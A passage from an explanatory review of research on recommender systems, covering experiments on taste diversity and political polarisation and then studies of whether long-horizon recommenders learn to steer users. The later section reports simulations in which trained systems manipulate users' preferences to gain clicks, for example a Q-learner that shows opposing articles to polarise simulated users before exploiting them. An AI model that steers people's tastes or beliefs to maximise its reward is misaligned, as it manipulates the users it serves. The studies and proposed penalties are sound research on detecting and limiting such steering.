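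The entropy figures also depend on how podcasts are labelled. If a podcast has several category labels, Holtz and colleagues divide each stream equally among them. One parenting podcast has four labels, so someone who streams only that podcast scores 2 bits, while someone who streams ten different true-crime podcasts, each with only that label, scores 0. Many people in the experiment streamed very little. Those who streamed only because of personalisation averaged about 1.5 podcasts. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the fall in entropy came from people choosing podcasts with fewer labels.

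Listeners also became less alike. Holtz and colleagues measured how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average mix, and this distance rose by 6%. Individuals' consumption narrowed while people became less alike, which is the reverse of the "diversity paradox".

### How the baseline can reverse the conclusion

A retail experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) did find the paradox. As Holtz and colleagues summarise it, introducing a recommender left individual variety unchanged or increased it, but reduced variety across customers as a whole. Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to differences in algorithm, setting and measure, since they counted categories, whereas Lee and Hosanagar counted product sales. But Holtz and colleagues also measured how streams were spread over individual podcasts, and personalisation increased collective variety by that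 measure too, so the choice of measure cannot explain the whole difference.

The baseline may explain more of the difference between the two results. Lee and Hosanagar compared having a recommender with having none, whereas Spotify's control group saw a list of popular podcasts. That list showed everyone in a demographic group the same ten podcasts, so almost any personalised list would make their listening less alike.

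| Experiment | What it compared | One person's variety | Variety across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | Improved recommender with an older version | Up | Up |
| *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, news app | Personalised recommendations with a control group | Up, per day | Up, in that clicks went to less popular articles |
| Holtz and colleagues, Spotify | Personalised podcasts with popular ones | Down among listeners, up over all users | Up |
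| Lee and Hosanagar, online retail | Recommender with no recommender | Unchanged or up | Down |

Suppose a listener would play podcasts from three categories without recommendations, from five when shown a list of hits, and from four when shown a personalised list. The personalised list then adds one category compared with no recommendations and removes one compared with the list of hits. If the listener played podcasts from six categories last year, a before-and-after study would find a loss of two. All three results would be correct, but only the first shows whether the listener would have had more variety without a recommender.

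### Who follows recommendations

Studies without random assignment have a further problem, because people decide how much to use recommendations. According to Holtz and colleagues, Anderson and co-authors (2020) analysed Spotify's listening records and found that listening was less diverse when an algorithm chose the music than when users did. People whose listening became more diverse over time had also moved away from algorithmic recommendations.

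Recommendations might have caused this, but so might differences in who uses them and on what occasions. Suppose a service has 100 explorers, who play ten genres each, and 100 routine listeners, who play four. Recommendations have no effect on anyone, but 80 of the routine listeners use them and only 20 of the explorers do. The listeners who use recommendations then average 5.2 genres, and the others average 8.8. Even if recommendations added one genre for everyone who used them, those listeners would average only 6.2, and an analyst could easily conclude that the system was narrowing their listening when it was broadening it.

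The same can happen within one person's listening. Someone may let an algorithm choose quiet piano music for work, then pick a varied set of songs for a party themselves. The difference between the two sessions would reflect what the person wanted as well as any effect of the algorithm.

### A session, a day or a month

Auditors can study a recommender without the platform's cooperation by running bot accounts with fixed interests. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok's feed strongly increased the share of videos that matched a bot's interests, typically within the first 200 videos. Diversity then declined gradually, and the bots whose interests the feed amplified most were shown fewer new hashtags.

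These results describe what the feed showed, and the feed was adapting to behaviour programmed into the bots. A bot programmed to favour cooking videos keeps favouring them however many it is shown. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) notes that bot behaviour is often unrealistic and less diverse than that of real users. It also reports that audits of TikTok are hard to reproduce and that their findings soon go out of date.

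*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), which analyses TikTok viewing over time, finds that over short periods people spent much of their viewing time on a few groups of similar videos. But those groups changed, and over longer periods viewing covered a much broader set of topics. For example, someone who watches a single topic each day, and a different one every day of the week, would have a topic entropy of 0 bits each day and 2.8 bits over the week. An audit of one session could therefore report severe narrowing for someone whose viewing is varied over a month.

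### After the recommendations stop

The strongest evidence of a lasting effect comes from a week-long campaign for social good in 2022, when a Chinese short-video service reminded users to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Luo, Yao and Zhang, analyses 200,000 of the users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave half of them a better chance of seeing a clip in which a celebrity told them to go to sleep. Each user received at most one boosted clip. Late-night use nevertheless rose by 14.75% during the campaign, overall use rose by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks.

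Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, and that it learned this from their responses to the clips. If so, the original feed was too narrow for those users' existing tastes. The experiment measured use and the mix of content but not overall diversity, so it does not show whether the new feed was broader.

On Spotify, where the recommendations stayed the same throughout the test, the effects on the number and variety of podcasts shrank quickly after it ended, and some disappeared. During the test, people in the personalised group also found less varied podcasts elsewhere in the app, with entropy 3.3% lower. Holtz and colleagues took this as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences, but this difference also faded after the test. Spotify first withdrew the shelf from everyone and then, in late May, gave everyone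 the personalised version, so the two groups can be compared without the shelf only in the first few weeks after the test.

This is evidence against a lasting change in taste, but the exposure was very brief because the shelf disappeared as soon as a user had played or followed a single podcast.

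## Does recommendation push people's views apart?

The experiments in the previous section measured what people watch, read and listen to. In politics, the worry is that recommendations also change what people believe and drive opposing camps further apart. Models of biased assimilation predict that this can happen even if everyone sees the same posts. Since 2020, researchers have tested the idea by changing the feeds of tens of thousands of people and then asking them about their politics.

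People can move apart in their positions on issues such as gun control. They can also come to dislike the other party's supporters more, which political scientists call affective polarisation. Surveys often measure this dislike with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Either change can happen without the other, since people who agree about the minimum wage may still detest each other's party. Some experiments also record which accounts people go on to follow, because this affects what they see later.

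### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, Nyhan and colleagues (2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*) cut the amount of content 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more content from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation and how extreme the users' views were.

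In a related experiment, Guess and co-authors replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Over three months, people saw different content, but several political attitudes did not measurably change (Clementson, 2026, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*).

Both experiments took something away from existing users, so they tested whether having less of it would change those users' views, not whether the feed had influenced them in the first place. Politics and news were also only a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook, so even a large change in the mix of sources may have had little effect on the political content they saw.

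### More slant on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, instead made recommendations more partisan. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on a YouTube-like website with real YouTube videos. The first experiment was about gun control and the others were about the minimum wage.

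In the first three experiments, each person started with a video the researchers had picked, then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four. On a slanted menu, three videos took the same side as the one the person had just watched and one took the opposite side. On a balanced menu, two videos took each side. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. The researchers asked people for their views on the issue about a week before the session and again right after it, and averaged the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

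Slanted menus changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points among conservatives and rose by 6 among liberals. Each person made four choices, so these shifts amount to about half a video per conservative and a quarter of a video per liberal. Large effects on attitudes would therefore have been surprising.

Attitudes hardly changed. The only significant shifts were in the third experiment, where slanted menus made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on the index and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Neither shift appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same issue with a different sample.

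Twenty-three minutes was long enough for the first video to have an effect. Moderates were randomly assigned a liberal or a conservative video to start with. Among those then shown slanted menus, the ones who had started with the conservative video ended up slightly more conservative. Among those shown balanced menus, there was no clear difference. A slanted recommender may reinforce the first video's effect while a balanced one dilutes it, but a significant effect under one system and no significant effect under the other does not show that the two systems differ.

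The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become increasingly extreme. People watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and the increase had no detectable effect on their views. The real recommendations that Liu and colleagues collected did not become more extreme either, and extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones. But those recommendations were not based on anyone's viewing history, so they may differ from what a regular viewer of extreme videos would see.

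### What a null result rules out

Among conservatives in the gun control experiment, slanted menus had no significant effect on attitudes, and the 95% confidence interval went up to 0.04. The attitude index averages five questions with five possible answers each, so moving up one answer on every question adds 0.25 to a person's score. If 16% of people did that and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. The experiment is good evidence against any larger average shift from one session on this issue.

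It is weaker evidence about individuals, because the average would also rise by 0.04 if 8% of people moved up two answers on every question and the rest did not change their answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a small group of highly susceptible viewers.

The result is also weak evidence about the effect of repeated viewing. Suppose each session moves a person by 0.002, a twentieth of the upper limit. If these shifts add up and never fade, they total 0.2 after 100 sessions, a large change on this index. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades between sessions, the total levels off at 0.02. A one-session experiment cannot distinguish these cases because it cannot detect a shift of 0.002. The smallest effects that the first three experiments could reliably detect were 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. Since precision improves only with the square root of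 the sample size, detecting 0.002 would take at least 100 times as many people, and Liu and colleagues already had trouble recruiting enough.

### Hostile posts and dislike of the other side

A feed can also become more or less hostile without changing which side it favours. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such changes on X users during the 2024 US election campaign in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 under a new title. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between parties.

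After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed the hostile posts far down the feed, so the treated group saw 91% fewer than the control group. Their warmth towards the other party rose by 2.11 degrees relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the user's own politics. Exposure to hostile posts rose by 23% and warmth fell by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79).

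Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny or about twice as large as the estimates. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as Piccardi and colleagues had predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They compare the size of each effect to at least three years of the long-run rise in affective polarisation in the United States, but this does not mean that the effect lasts. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended. Effects on anger and sadness, which were clear in short surveys inside the feed, were no longer significant by then.

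A larger, longer experiment found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, posts that defied political stereotypes, or reliable news. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

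Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The reported significance level (p < 0.05) implies a 95% interval from just above zero to roughly 0.05. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. This figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 2.11 degrees on X, which measured only warmth towards the other side. Neither support for partisan violence nor empathy with the other side changed significantly.

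Several features of this experiment could have weakened the effect or made it less representative. The extension worked only on desktop computers, although people do most of their scrolling on phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, just over a fifth answered the last survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the groups, but people who keep such an extension for months may not be typical users.

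Both experiments show that a feed's content can change how people feel about the other side. They do not show that today's algorithms make people more hostile than a feed with no algorithm would, because they used the platforms' existing feeds as the comparison.

### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

That comparison requires a group of users without the algorithm. In 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active US users to spend about seven weeks on one feed or the other, assigned at random. About a quarter of the 4,965 who finished had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment measured the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

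The effects below are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper's text gives them.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |
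| Conservative share of accounts followed | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.31) | +0.01, not significant |

For instance, people who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2), and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively (1.8 to 13.0). The algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and far fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did.

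The shift seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, though the sample was too small to test the difference between the groups reliably. If that difference is real, the algorithm polarised views on these issues by widening the gap between the parties, which an equal shift by everyone would not have done. There was no detectable change in how much people disliked the other side.

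The last column of the table is the most relevant to the 2020 experiments. The estimate and p-value for political views imply a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. If switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, the result should have been about −0.12, or −0.04 if the true effect of switching it on were at the low end of its own interval. Both values lie outside the −0.03 to 0.06 interval.

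Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Users who tried the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. Posts by conservative accounts then made up a larger share of the chronological feeds these users had, or would have had, without the algorithm. The share was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than for people who had never switched, an increase of 60%. People who turn the algorithm off still follow those accounts, so much of what it introduced stays in their feeds. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram could have missed an earlier effect for the same reason.

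Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. This fits their explanation, because quitting a platform removes the followed accounts as well. But quitting also changes much else, such as how people spend their time.

The asymmetry may also exist because people on the chronological feed had deliberately left X's default, and such people may react differently to an algorithm from those who never changed the setting. The results held when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not adjust for unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control. Randomly assigning new users to one feed or the other from their first day would avoid this problem.

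### Short treatments and slow changes

Models of preference dynamics often describe thousands of rounds, whereas these treatments lasted between 23 minutes and a few months. In the longest, Stray and colleagues switched on their rankings between early September and early October and last surveyed attitudes in mid-January, after three to four months of treatment. They suspect they measured the full effect, because platforms' experience suggests that users adjust to changes in an algorithm within about three months. But users may get used to a new feed long before it affects their political loyalties.

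Different attitudes probably change at different speeds. In its summary of the X experiment, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues shift fairly quickly, while political identity may take much longer than several weeks to change. That would explain why views on Ukraine moved and partisanship did not. But speed cannot be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues found that a week of fewer hostile posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party. They pushed the most hostile posts so far down the feed that people saw very few of them, whereas X's two feeds may differ much less in hostility.

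The participants had also had years to form their political views; in the X experiment, their average age was about 50. If political views change most early on, as tastes do in the model of Lankireddy and colleagues, these experiments may have missed most of any effect. A null result in middle-aged adults during a presidential campaign is equally compatible with a larger effect on teenagers forming their first political opinions and with no effect on anyone. None of these experiments followed young people for long enough to tell which is true.

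### When everyone's feed changes

All the field experiments changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users. If a platform changed its algorithm for everybody, each person would also interact with other people whose feeds had changed. *Opinion dynamics (2025)*, a review of research on how opinions spread, makes this point about feed experiments. It also reports evidence that people become more extreme and more hostile to the other side after talking in like-minded groups, and less hostile after talking in mixed ones.

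A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new feed directly shifts a person's attitude by d, and the person also picks up a fraction b of the average shift among the people they interact with. An experiment on scattered individuals measures only d, because their friends have not changed. If everyone gets the new feed, the shift s satisfies s = d + bs, so

s = d/(1 − b).

If d is 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the effect Stray and colleagues found, the shift for the whole population is 0.06 when b is 0.5 and 0.3 when b is 0.9. If people react against one another, so that b is −0.5, the shift is 0.02. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to grow, since other research suggests that less polarised users share less polarising posts, but their experiment could not measure b.

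Algorithms also influence what people post. Clementson argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, which gradually changes what is available for anyone to see. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, point out that this affects the chronological feed too. If politicians write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards anger, those posts also reach followers who have switched the algorithm off. Because these followers are the control group, comparing the two feeds misses this part of the algorithm's effect.

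Researchers could measure b by changing the feeds of whole groups of friends and comparing those groups with others whose feeds stay the same. This comparison would still largely miss the effect on what people post, because the most widely read accounts write for an audience far larger than any one group.

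## Would a recommender that plans ahead learn to steer taste, and when is that wrong?

A recommender can change users' tastes without accounting for the change, as the bandit of Lankireddy and colleagues does. But a system that maximises clicks over many rounds can get more of them by changing tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Agarwal and Brown built such steering into their algorithm for scale-bounded scores. A general-purpose learning method could learn to steer even if no designer planned it.

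### A two-evening example

Suppose a service shows Ana one item on each of two evenings. At first she clicks on a comedy with probability 0.5 and on a true-crime episode with probability 0.3. Seeing a comedy raises her chance of clicking on another to 0.6. Seeing a true-crime episode raises her chance of clicking on another to 0.9 and lowers her chance of clicking on a comedy to 0.2.

| Shown on both evenings | First evening | Second evening | Expected clicks |
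|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| True crime | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A system that maximises only the next click shows comedy twice. This strengthens Ana's taste for comedy, but by accident, since the system would show the same items if her taste were fixed. A system that maximises total clicks shows true crime twice, and does so only because this changes her taste. If her taste were fixed, it would show comedy, which would bring 1.0 clicks against 0.6 for true crime.

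The system can do this without any intention or concept of taste. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise reward over many steps, favours the sequences of items that brought the most clicks, and those click counts include the effect of earlier items on Ana.

Steering loses clicks at the start and gains more later, so it becomes more worthwhile as the number of rounds grows. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* for a simple case where preferences change once and irreversibly. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

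Making a recommender plan only one step ahead is not a reliable fix. Such a recommender will choose clickbait that gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, whereas one with a longer horizon takes that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Learners that were supposed to look one step ahead

It can also be hard to make a system short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 0.5 points in the current round and raises it by 1 point in the next. They set their learners to maximise only the current round's reward, so they should never have cooperated, and ordinary ones hardly ever did.

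The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Although the reward had not changed, learners in large populations often came to cooperate, because copies that had cooperated earlier now had higher scores and survived. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes had the same problem without any selection between copies. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate in the same rounds in which its earlier cooperation paid off.

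Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose system predicted what each user would click on and put an article of that type at the top of the page. They assumed that this raised the user's interest in the topic, and that users came back more often if they liked the top article. The system could therefore become more accurate by changing people's interests, or by keeping predictable users and losing the rest. The second way would narrow what the audience reads even if nobody's taste changed.

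In 20 pairs of runs, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of user was left. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more change only at accuracies above 60%.

As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This largely worked in the game but not in the simulated news service. Its users would have changed under any recommender, so the experiment is evidence about how the training method affects the size of the change, not about real readers.

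### A recommender that polarises its users first

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) proposes a test for steering. A system exploits "user tampering" if its recommendations differ from those it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. In the two-evening example, showing Ana true crime meets this definition and showing her comedy does not.

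In one experiment, a Q-learning system was trained to recommend 30 political articles in a row to each of five simulated users, who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user initially clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.4, and on centrist and right-wing ones with probability 0.1 each. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw an article from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on articles from their own side rose, up to a limit of 0.75.

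With left-wing users, the trained system went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed which side the user was on.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often.

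It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user did not react to opposing views, and got articles that matched their initial taste. The same three phases appeared with four users who had not been part of the training.

Steering could have increased total clicks even if it took many articles to change the strongly left-wing user's taste. Showing this user only left-wing articles would bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks if their taste stayed the same. If m right-wing articles were enough to raise the click probability from 0.4 to 0.75, steering would bring 0.1m + 0.75(30 − m) clicks, which is about 18 for m = 7 and still more than 12 for m = 16.

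But a much simpler system got a similar number of clicks. It recommended the first ten articles at random and then kept to the source with the highest click rate. About three of the ten random picks would have come from the opposing side, so it also polarised users a little, but only by chance. The Q-learning system still learned the steering strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans based their simulated users' reaction on an experiment in which seeing opposing views made people more polarised, but the wider evidence for this reaction is mixed. Their simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and exploit this reaction if people have it.

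### Estimating the shift before release

A platform could try to predict how a new recommender would change people's tastes before releasing it. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose a method with four steps:

1. Train a neural network on logs of what users saw and picked. The network infers each user's preferences from their history and uses them to predict the next pick.
2. Simulate how these users would choose, and how their preferences would change, under the new recommender.
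3. Compare the result with two "safe" reference points, which are the users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.
4. Retrain the recommender to maximise the sum of three scores. They measure how well the chosen items match the user's current preferences, the initial ones, and those under random recommendations.

The researchers simulated all the users because they needed to know the users' true preferences to check the estimates. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a system could get more engagement by shifting preferences there. The table shows average total scores.

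| Items judged by | Next-click system | Planner | Planner with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planner got 31% more engagement than the next-click system, but the items users chose were worth nothing by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this damage. It also reduced the planner's engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but which left it below the next-click system. A platform that earns money from engagement would have little commercial reason to adopt the penalised planner.

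In practice a platform would have to train the planner on the network's simulated users. When the penalised planner was trained this way, its three scores added up to 15.52 under the true preference dynamics, close to the 16.05 it reached when trained on those dynamics directly. The network's estimate was less reliable for the planner without a penalty, giving a total of 7.17 when the correct figure was 3.36. The network still ranked the two planners correctly, but it greatly understated how harmful the unpenalised one was.

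The method also needs varied data, which Carroll and colleagues got by using logs from several recommenders. If a service offered everyone one comedy and one drama every evening, no one could learn from its logs whether choices change taste, as the comparison between Pólya's urn and fixed tastes showed.

### Long-term engagement on working platforms

Platforms train recommenders for the long term. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that uses early signals, such as negative reactions and "rabbit hole" browsing, as stand-ins for whether users will keep coming back. In long online tests, the system increased engagement and retention.

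Such gains are not evidence of steering, because people also stay longer when a system gets better at finding what they already like. This seems to have happened after the Chinese sleep campaign. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, if the feed changes because the system has discovered existing tastes, the response should be largest among the users it was least certain about.

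A platform could test for steering directly by randomly assigning users to a long-term system or a next-click system for several months, then showing both groups the same items, as Hohnhold and colleagues did with ads. The experiments on Netflix, Spotify and X did not isolate the effect of planning further ahead.

Users may also resist being steered. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Under some conditions, these users are better off if they adapt their resistance over time, even though they consume less content. A platform that earns money from consumption would then benefit if users didn't resist.

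### Whose preferences should count?

The penalty in the 2022 paper treats two sets of preferences as safe, but neither is obviously the right standard. Suppose Ana has acquired her taste for true crime, and we measure how much she likes something by her chance of clicking on it. By her old taste, a week of comedy is worth 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 and a week of true crime is worth 2.1. By her new taste, comedy is worth 1.4 and true crime 6.3. Ana would have objected to the change beforehand but would be glad of it afterwards.

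In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for such cases. One of their examples is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he values the experience at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. Each of the eight standards has a weakness:

| Preferences used to judge the system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
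| Those the person has at each moment | Over three or more rounds, the best plan is to make Bob a believer |
| Those the person ends up with | Making Bob a believer is best even over a single round |
| Those the person started with | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one, and wins him back if he changes his mind |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system has no reason to help people improve on how they would have changed anyway |
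| Those at each moment, with any departure from natural change forbidden | The best plan is often to do nothing |
| Those at the next moment only | Clickbait can still be the best choice |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
| Every set the person could come to have, all of which must rate the system at least as good as no system | The only permitted plan may be to do nothing |

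Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning usually follow the standard in the first row, because they count each click when it happens.

A system that evaluates outcomes by a person's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet although it would not make him happy. The system encourages him to become one. He then dislikes the life, at a value of −10 per round, but the system keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts. The same standard can also block useful change. A therapy chatbot that follows it may reinforce unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

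Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in the conspiracy example can also describe a change that seems acceptable. Suppose Bob's first evening at the opera is worth −100 to him, and every later one is worth +100 because he has come to love it. The mathematics is the same, so each standard gives the same answer in both cases. Yet many people would welcome Bob's new love of opera and object to the change in the conspiracy example. Whether a change is legitimate must therefore depend on something besides how much the person likes each item before and after.

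Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models also include which changes in their own tastes people would welcome or reject. For example, Ana might want to learn to like opera, and Bob might want never to be drawn into conspiracy theories. A system would have to ask people about these wishes, because clicks do not reveal them.

How the change came about may matter too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers AI systems that learn from people's moral judgements, which can differ from one occasion to the next. If someone's later answers reflect better-formed views, the system should give them more weight. If the answers vary at random, the system should use methods that are robust to noise. Choosing between these approaches requires knowing why the answers changed.

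### When acquiring a taste is a benefit

Lankireddy and colleagues give a harmless example of a recommender's influence, in which a listener discovers her new favourite album. A system that avoided every change of taste would have prevented that discovery.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form preferences through what they do, rather than acting on a fixed set. They cite research in which choosing something made people value it more, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. They also note that societies shape some preferences on purpose. Schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. If every feed design encourages some tastes and discourages others, designers influence users' tastes whether or not they think about it.

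This argument undermines the case for banning all influence, but it does not justify every influence a recommender has. A school or health campaign usually states its aim, and people can argue about that aim. A recommender that maximises clicks may push people towards a taste only because that taste is easy to satisfy.

Kanwal and Tran propose several conditions for acceptable influence, including that people endorse the change on reflection and that it is "epistemically grounded". Endorsement alone would not protect Bob, because once he believes the conspiracy theories he is glad to have found them. The second condition could separate his two cases if it means that a change should not rest on false beliefs, since his enthusiasm for conspiracy theories does and his love of opera does not. This condition helps less with Ana, because a taste for true crime need not rest on false beliefs.

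### Relying on recommendations and knowing one's own taste

Judging a change in taste by a person's earlier preferences also assumes that she knew them. Someone who has never been to the opera may wrongly believe she dislikes it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns her preferences from experience and a provider who decides which experiences to offer her. She learns her preferences if the offers vary enough, but may not if certain features always occur together in what she tries. For example, if every comedy Ana sees is short and every drama is long, she cannot tell whether she likes comedy or short programmes.

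In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo compare people who choose for themselves with people who always follow a recommender. Both groups start out unsure of their tastes and learn only from what they consume. Before watching a film, they can see some of its features, such as its genre, but not others, such as a surprise ending. The recommender has other viewers' ratings, which reflect the hidden features too.

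Let g be the average difference in enjoyment between the best film for a person and the film that looks best from its visible features. Someone who chooses alone loses at least g per film, even if they know their own taste perfectly. Rafieian and Zuo prove that after T films, following the recommender gains at least

gT − √(2σ²rHT),

where σ measures the noise in ratings, r is the number of dimensions the recommender needs to describe taste, and H is its initial uncertainty about the person's best film. The first term eventually outgrows the second, so relying on the recommender is rational in the long run. With σ = 0.5 and r = 40, values that Rafieian and Zuo take from research on films, and a catalogue of 1,000 films about which the recommender knows nothing of the person's taste, the bound is positive after about 550 films if g is half a star.

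They then simulated choices for 400 MovieLens users who had each rated more than 420 films, and used the real ratings as measures of enjoyment. The recommender soon made better choices than a simulated user who knew exactly how much they valued 50 descriptive tags and a film's average rating. But simulated users who always followed it learned less about their own tastes, and when they had to choose a film without it, they chose worse than users who had explored on their own.

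The recommender's advantage may be smaller with real people, who can watch a trailer or ask a friend as well as read tags. Heavy raters may also differ from ordinary viewers. When Rafieian and Zuo made the recommender unavailable 30% of the time, users learned nearly as much as independent users and still got most of the recommender's benefit.

In the model, true taste never changes, so it describes a loss of self-knowledge rather than a narrowing of taste. Each could make the other worse. Rafieian and Zuo warn that people who do not know their own preferences are easier to manipulate. Such people would also find it harder to tell whether a recommender had helped them discover a taste they already had or had given them a new one.

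## What keeps taste broad, and what does it cost?

Suppose Ana picks the comedy 80% of the time when a service offers her one comedy and one drama. A service that wants to protect variety has to decide what to keep steady:

- **The variety it shows.** The service keeps offering one of each. Ana still picks comedy 80% of the time, so the entropy of her choices is 0.72 bits.
- **The variety she chooses.** Agarwal and Brown's entropy requirement has this aim. To get an even split, the service has to offer her two dramas on 37.5% of evenings, because 80% of the remaining 62.5% is half.
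- **Her taste.** The service picks menus so that a year from now she would still choose comedy 80% of the time from an even menu. Carroll and colleagues' penalty on induced shifts has a similar aim. It preserves a narrow taste as faithfully as a broad one.

### Re-ranking what people see

Diversity re-ranking changes the variety of items shown. The system scores each item separately, then builds a list one item at a time, lowering the scores of items similar to those already on the list. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a large short-video platform that diversifies its lists in a final "packing" stage, after ranking.

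Suppose a service has three places to fill on a list and scores each title by its predicted chance of a click. Three comedies score 0.50, 0.48 and 0.45, a drama scores 0.40 and a documentary scores 0.30. Each comedy added to the list lowers the scores of the remaining comedies by a fixed penalty.

| Penalty | Resulting list | Predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three comedies | 1.43 |
| 0.10 | Comedy, drama, comedy | 1.38 |
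| 0.20 | Comedy, drama, documentary | 1.20 |

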